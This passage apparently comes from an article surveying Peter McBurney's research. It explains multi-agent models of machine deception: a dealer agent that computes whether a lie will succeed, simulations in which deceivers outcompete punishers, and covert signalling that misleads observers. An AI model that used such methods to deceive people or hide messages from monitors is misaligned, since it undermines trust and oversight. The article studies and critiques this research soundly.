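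After 20,000 training steps, the decoder identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, chose a square one step away for another 12, and chose a square two steps away for the last. Random guessing would on average get one goal exactly right and land within one step of about four, so the decoder had learned roughly what nearly every message meant. Cope and McBurney took the near misses as a sign that it had learned similarities in meaning between messages.

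The test was easier than a real case in one important way, because the demonstrations came from the same trained walker that the decoder used to make its predictions. The decoder therefore already had an accurate model of how the listener chose its routes, which an observer in practice would also have to guess.

Different languages can also produce the same behaviour. One speaker might name the square, which requires 25 different messages, while another names only a direction, which requires four. Both can guide the listener along an equally short route, but the messages in one language can't be matched one-to-one with those in the other. The experiment avoided this problem by giving every goal its own message.

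Cope and McBurney suggested that their approach might help decode covert signalling between AI agents, in which messages that look readable carry a second, hidden meaning. That would be much harder, because the decoder relies on agents pursuing a known goal as efficiently as they can, and agents that knew someone was watching could take a detour to mislead the observer.

### Explanations that people can question

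McBurney also kept working on dialogues with designed rules. *Explanation-Question-Response dialogue*, which he wrote with Federico Castagna and Parsons, appeared in *Argument & Computation* in 2025 and presented such dialogues as a tool for explaining AI systems. The three had already worked with Alexandra Garton, Sassoon and Sklar on EQRbot, a 2023 chatbot that gives explanations of this kind. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 194 papers by McBurney from 2000 to 2025 and none from 2026.

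Dialogue is appealing because one explanation rarely suits everyone. If a program advises against a medicine because of a patient's kidneys, the doctor may want to know which test result it relied on, while the patient may want to know whether a lower dose would be safe. In a dialogue each can ask their own question, so a single explanation doesn't have to cover both in advance.

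## How deception entered the research, 2012 to 2026

A dialogue like this is useful only if the program answers honestly. No title on McBurney's publication list mentions deception until 2018, when he began writing about it with Stefan Sarkadi, a doctoral student at King's. Several of his earlier projects dealt with closely related problems.

### Possible precursors

Between 2011 and 2014, McBurney, Parsons, Sklar and others wrote several papers on using arguments to decide whom to trust. For example, if a stranger tells an agent that a road is closed, the agent might argue that a reliable colleague vouches for the stranger, or that the stranger was wrong last week.

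In 2012 and 2013, McBurney also worked with Hadjinikolis, Modgil and Black on opponent modelling in persuasion dialogues, where an agent estimates what its opponent believes and chooses its arguments accordingly. The agent can use this estimate to skip points the opponent already accepts, or to deceive the opponent by finding a falsehood they will believe.

In 2014, two years after the paper on cyber weapons, McBurney, Luck, Parsons, Martin Chapman and Gareth Tyson presented hide-and-seek as an abstract game for cyber security. A good hider has to predict where the seeker will look, so players of this game also benefit from knowing what their opponent expects.

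Two of these projects have a direct link to the deception model that McBurney, Sarkadi and others published in 2019. Their paper cites the 2013 paper on opponent modelling, which Chapman co-wrote, to support the idea that machines can model other minds. It also takes its example of a car sale partly from *When is it okay to lie?*, a 2004 paper by Sklar, Parsons and Davies. So Parsons had published on lying agents 14 years before the first joint paper with Sarkadi. McBurney also co-wrote a 2014 report on social intelligence with Cristiano Castelfranchi, who had argued in 2000 that computers would necessarily deceive people and one another.

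McBurney therefore had relevant methods and colleagues by 2014, but these connections do not show that he was already planning to study deception.

### The collaboration with Sarkadi

Sarkadi studied philosophy in Timișoara and cognitive science in Edinburgh before a doctorate at King's, according to the King's College London profile *Stefan Sarkadi*. The thesis was called *Deception*. The profile does not name a supervisor. McBurney may well have supervised the thesis, since he wrote five papers with Sarkadi in 2018 and 2019, but Parsons co-wrote all five.

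In *Deception* (2018), a short single-author paper, Sarkadi explained why the subject was of interest. Fake news had shown how easily people could be manipulated with powerful tools, and those tools might one day act on their own. Sarkadi also thought that no theory of communication was complete without deception, and that models of deception could help people prevent machines from deceiving them. Sarkadi also wanted to give intelligence analysts better methods for handling deception.

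Sarkadi co-authored every title about deception on McBurney's list, which runs to 2024, and has often published on the subject without McBurney. Most likely, Sarkadi brought the topic, and McBurney and Parsons contributed their experience with dialogue games and models of agents. This is inferred from authorship and dates, and Parsons's earlier paper on lying makes it less certain.

### Lying, bullshit and deception

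In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (2018), Panisson, Sarkadi, McBurney, Parsons and Rafael Bordini described a program that could be dishonest in three ways.

Suppose a dealer's agent tells a buyer's agent that a car is safe. The dealer's agent is lying if it believes the car is unsafe. It is bullshitting, in the philosophical sense, if it has no idea whether the car is safe. It is deceiving if it intends the buyer's agent to reach a conclusion that the dealer's agent thinks is false, such as that the car is worth buying.

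A deceiver often lies but does not have to. Sarkadi gave the example of someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend, so that the friend reasonably concludes that they like it. A deceiver can even tell the truth to a listener who expects a lie and will believe the opposite. A sincerity condition would not prevent this, because the deceiver believes what they assert.

### Modelling the other agent's mind

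The 2018 program assumed complete certainty and did not simulate its target's reasoning. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) added uncertainty and simulation. The researchers gave the deceiver a *theory of mind*, a model of what another agent believes, wants or intends.

In their example, a dealer wants to sell a car that it believes is unsafe, and knows that the buyer will want any car it believes is safe. The buyer asks about safety. The dealer imagines giving each possible answer and works out what the buyer would conclude. Only "safe" leads to a sale, so the dealer then estimates whether that lie would succeed:

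estimated success = trust × skill × confidence.

Trust is how much the buyer trusts the dealer's answer, skill is how well the dealer communicates and reads that trust, and confidence is how sure the dealer is of its model of the buyer. A reckless dealer lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous buyer believes an answer if trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical buyer only if it is at least 0.75.

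If all three values are 0.8, estimated success is 0.512. A reckless dealer lies, a sceptical buyer believes it, and the deception works.

If trust is only 0.4, estimated success is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, so a cautious dealer does not risk a lie and admits that the car is unsafe. But the sceptical buyer distrusts the dealer, believes the opposite, and concludes that it should buy the car. With the same numbers, a reckless dealer would have lied, since 0.256 is just above its threshold, and the buyer would have reached the truth by believing the opposite of the lie.

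Sarkadi and colleagues called the cautious dealer's case "unintended deception" and considered it their most significant result. They concluded that sceptics can help deceivers get what they want without the risk of lying.

This result depends on the model's assumption that the buyer must believe the opposite of any answer it distrusts. The table adds a third option, suspending judgement.

| Dealer's answer | Buyer believes it | Buyer believes the opposite | Buyer suspends judgement |
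|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (a lie) | Wants the car | Does not want it | Reaches no conclusion |
| "Unsafe" (the truth) | Does not want it | Wants the car | Reaches no conclusion |

A buyer that suspends judgement cannot be misled by either answer, but a buyer that reverses answers can be. Reversing an answer makes sense only if the answer is more likely to be false than true. If trust is the probability that an answer is true, reversal makes sense at 0.4. But the model's sceptic would also reverse an answer at 0.74, when the answer is probably true.

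The buyer also ignores the dealer's motives. A dealer that calls its own car unsafe is likely to lose a sale, so the buyer has good reason to believe the claim. Sarkadi and colleagues left building a buyer that could simulate the dealer's mind for future work.

The phrase "unintended deception" also conflicts with their main definition of deception, which requires an intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, for an ulterior goal. The cautious dealer would still like the buyer to believe the falsehood, but has given up trying to make that happen. The case does fit a separate definition of successful deception, which requires only that the target reach a false conclusion the deceiver wanted. "A mistake caused by distrust" would be a clearer description.

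A dealer that told the truth because it expected to be disbelieved would be deceiving in the full sense. The dealers in the model cannot plan this, because they simulate a buyer that believes whatever it hears. The buyer's distrust only lowers their estimate of success.

Sarkadi and colleagues implemented the model in an agent programming language and worked through every combination of dealer and buyer. They did not propose a way to measure trust, skill or confidence, so the model shows what follows from given values but not how often real agents would have those values.

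### Deception in a population

*The evolution of deception* (2021), by Sarkadi, Rutherford, McBurney, Parsons and Iyad Rahwan, moved the research from a single conversation to a population in which agents can copy one another's behaviour.

They used a *public goods game*, in which players may contribute to a common pool that is multiplied and split equally among everyone, including those who contributed nothing. In their version, five agents play at a time, each may contribute 1 unit, and the pool triples. If all five contribute, each gets back 3 and gains 2. If one contributes nothing, each agent gets 2.4, so that agent gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. Without punishment, therefore, each agent does better by not contributing. The pool represented shared knowledge, and contributing represented sharing true information.

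Some agents simply contribute, some openly defect, and some stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. Deceivers pay nothing but pretend to contribute. The other agents contribute and also police the game in one of these ways:

- *Peer-punishers* fine individual defectors after a game.
- *Pool-punishers* pay in advance for a system that fines defectors.
- *Interrogators* look for deceivers and fine those they catch.
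- *Peer-hybrids* and *pool-hybrids* combine interrogation with one of the two ways of punishing defectors.

Each simulation had 100 agents, all defectors at the start, and ran for 100,000 games. Agents tended to copy more successful strategies and occasionally tried one at random. Sarkadi and colleagues tested six combinations of strategies with two strengths of imitation, and ran 1,000 simulations for each condition. The table gives the average results when agents always copied the better strategy. The remaining agents stayed out of the games.

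| Game | Deceivers present? | Who polices | Contribute | Free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 2 | Yes | Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| 3 | Yes | Pool-punishers and interrogators | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| 4 | Yes | Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20.3% | 59.9% |
| 5 | Yes | Pool-hybrids | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| 6 | Yes | Peer-hybrids | 77.0% | 15.9% |

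Peer-punishers made up at least 99.8% of the population at both strengths of imitation when there were no deceivers. When deceivers were included, peer-punishers fell to about 13%, while defectors rose to 32% and deceivers made up 29%.

The payoff formulas help to explain the collapse. A lone defector among peer-punishers meets four of them in each game, and each fines it 0.7, so it loses 2.8 to save a contribution of 1. A deceiver saves the same contribution but escapes the fines. The model reduces a deceiver's payoff to reflect the mental effort of keeping up the pretence, but this reduction shrinks as trust rises, and trust is measured by the share of agents that do not openly defect. Where nobody openly defects, the reduction is zero. The first deceiver to appear among peer-punishers therefore does better than they do, and others copy it. Once the punishers have become rare, open defection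 becomes profitable again too. The collapse thus follows almost directly from the assumptions, and is little guide to how easily deception would spread where it takes effort even among trusting people.

The results for policing are less obvious. Adding separate interrogators did not help, probably because interrogators could not fine defectors and punishers could not fine deceivers.

Peer-hybrids could fine both defectors and deceivers. With the deceivers' skill set at 0.5, each peer-hybrid has a 50% chance of catching a deceiver and fining it 0.8. A lone deceiver facing four of them loses 1.6 on average, more than the contribution it saves. Pool-hybrids impose the same penalty on deceivers, but each also pays 0.7 in every game for the system that punishes defectors, even if there are none. Including its contribution, a pool-hybrid pays at least 1.7, so the deceiver still does slightly better.

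Peer-hybrids restored cooperation only when imitation was strong. With weaker imitation, 28% of agents contributed and 49% were free-riders. Even with strong imitation, the share of peer-hybrids varied widely between simulations (mean 74%, standard deviation 28 percentage points).

Success also depended on the deceivers being only moderately skilled. Sarkadi and colleagues found that deception won even against peer-hybrids when skill approached its maximum of 1. The formulas suggest that deception would become advantageous at much lower skill. At a skill of 0.7, each peer-hybrid has a 30% chance of catching a lone deceiver, whose expected loss is 0.96, less than the contribution it saves.

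In the second game, a higher tax to support the punishers increased deception, because honest cooperators paid the tax and deceivers did not. In the sixth game, however, a higher tax supported the peer-hybrids and reduced free-riding.

Interrogators in the simulations never fine an honest agent, so the model cannot show the kind of harm that excessive distrust caused in the 2019 example. All deceivers are also equally skilled, whereas research on people suggests that a few prolific liars tell most lies. Sarkadi and colleagues proposed fitting the model to such data in future work.

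They concluded that societies should avoid centralised regulation of public knowledge and let participants check and punish one another. One of their examples was Silk Road, an illegal online market where users could look up sellers' past statements and earn rewards for exposing bad sellers. The simulations support this advice only weakly. Pool-hybrids represent central regulation in the model, and they do badly partly because they pay for punishment whether or not anyone defects. A central regulator that spent money only when it received a complaint would avoid much of that cost.

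### Warnings about AI and later work

In a 2019 paper, McBurney and five co-authors wrote that machines with the reasons and ability to deceive "pose a serious future threat to the relation between humans and AI". In a 2021 paper, he and four co-authors predicted that machines able to deceive and to learn from social interactions would eventually adopt deception. They thought such machines might outwit people in public debate, but that other AI agents could counter them by serving as editors or investigative journalists. These are joint statements, so they do not show how McBurney alone would rank the danger.

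The simulations are limited evidence for the prediction because Sarkadi and colleagues gave their agents the option to deceive and made deception advantageous. The results show how deception can spread under those conditions, but not whether a machine would form its own reasons to deceive.

McBurney, Sarkadi, Benjamin Wright and Peta Masters edited *Deceptive AI* (2021), a volume of papers from two international workshops. According to McBurney's list, the first was held in Santiago de Compostela in August 2020 and the second in Montreal a year later. The *Projects* page of HIDE Lab, Sarkadi's research group, also lists earlier meetings on the subject, a 2015 symposium on deceptive and counter-deceptive machines and a 2017 workshop.

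Sarkadi has since continued this research with other colleagues. His publications include a 2023 paper on how deception can drive agents to develop more elaborate models of one another's minds. In 2024 he and Peter Lewis returned to lies, bullshit and deception to study how they evolve in a population. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (2023), Sarkadi, Mei and Awad examined what people in the United States thought of deceptive AI at work, and noted that it might sometimes be beneficial. Sarkadi also received a fellowship to develop AI that helps intelligence analysts by generating stories to explain what they observe. McBurney, Parsons and Sarkadi had written about deceptive storytelling in dialogue games in 2019.

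McBurney still supervises research on deception. King's College London's profile of Adithya Venkatadri Hulagadri, a current doctoral student, lists Gerard Canal as main supervisor, Sarkadi as second and McBurney as third. Hulagadri studies how deception evolves among agents that develop their own means of communication, which combines the topics of McBurney's papers with Sarkadi and his work with Cope. One aim is to identify incentives that might lead artificial agents to act against human interests.
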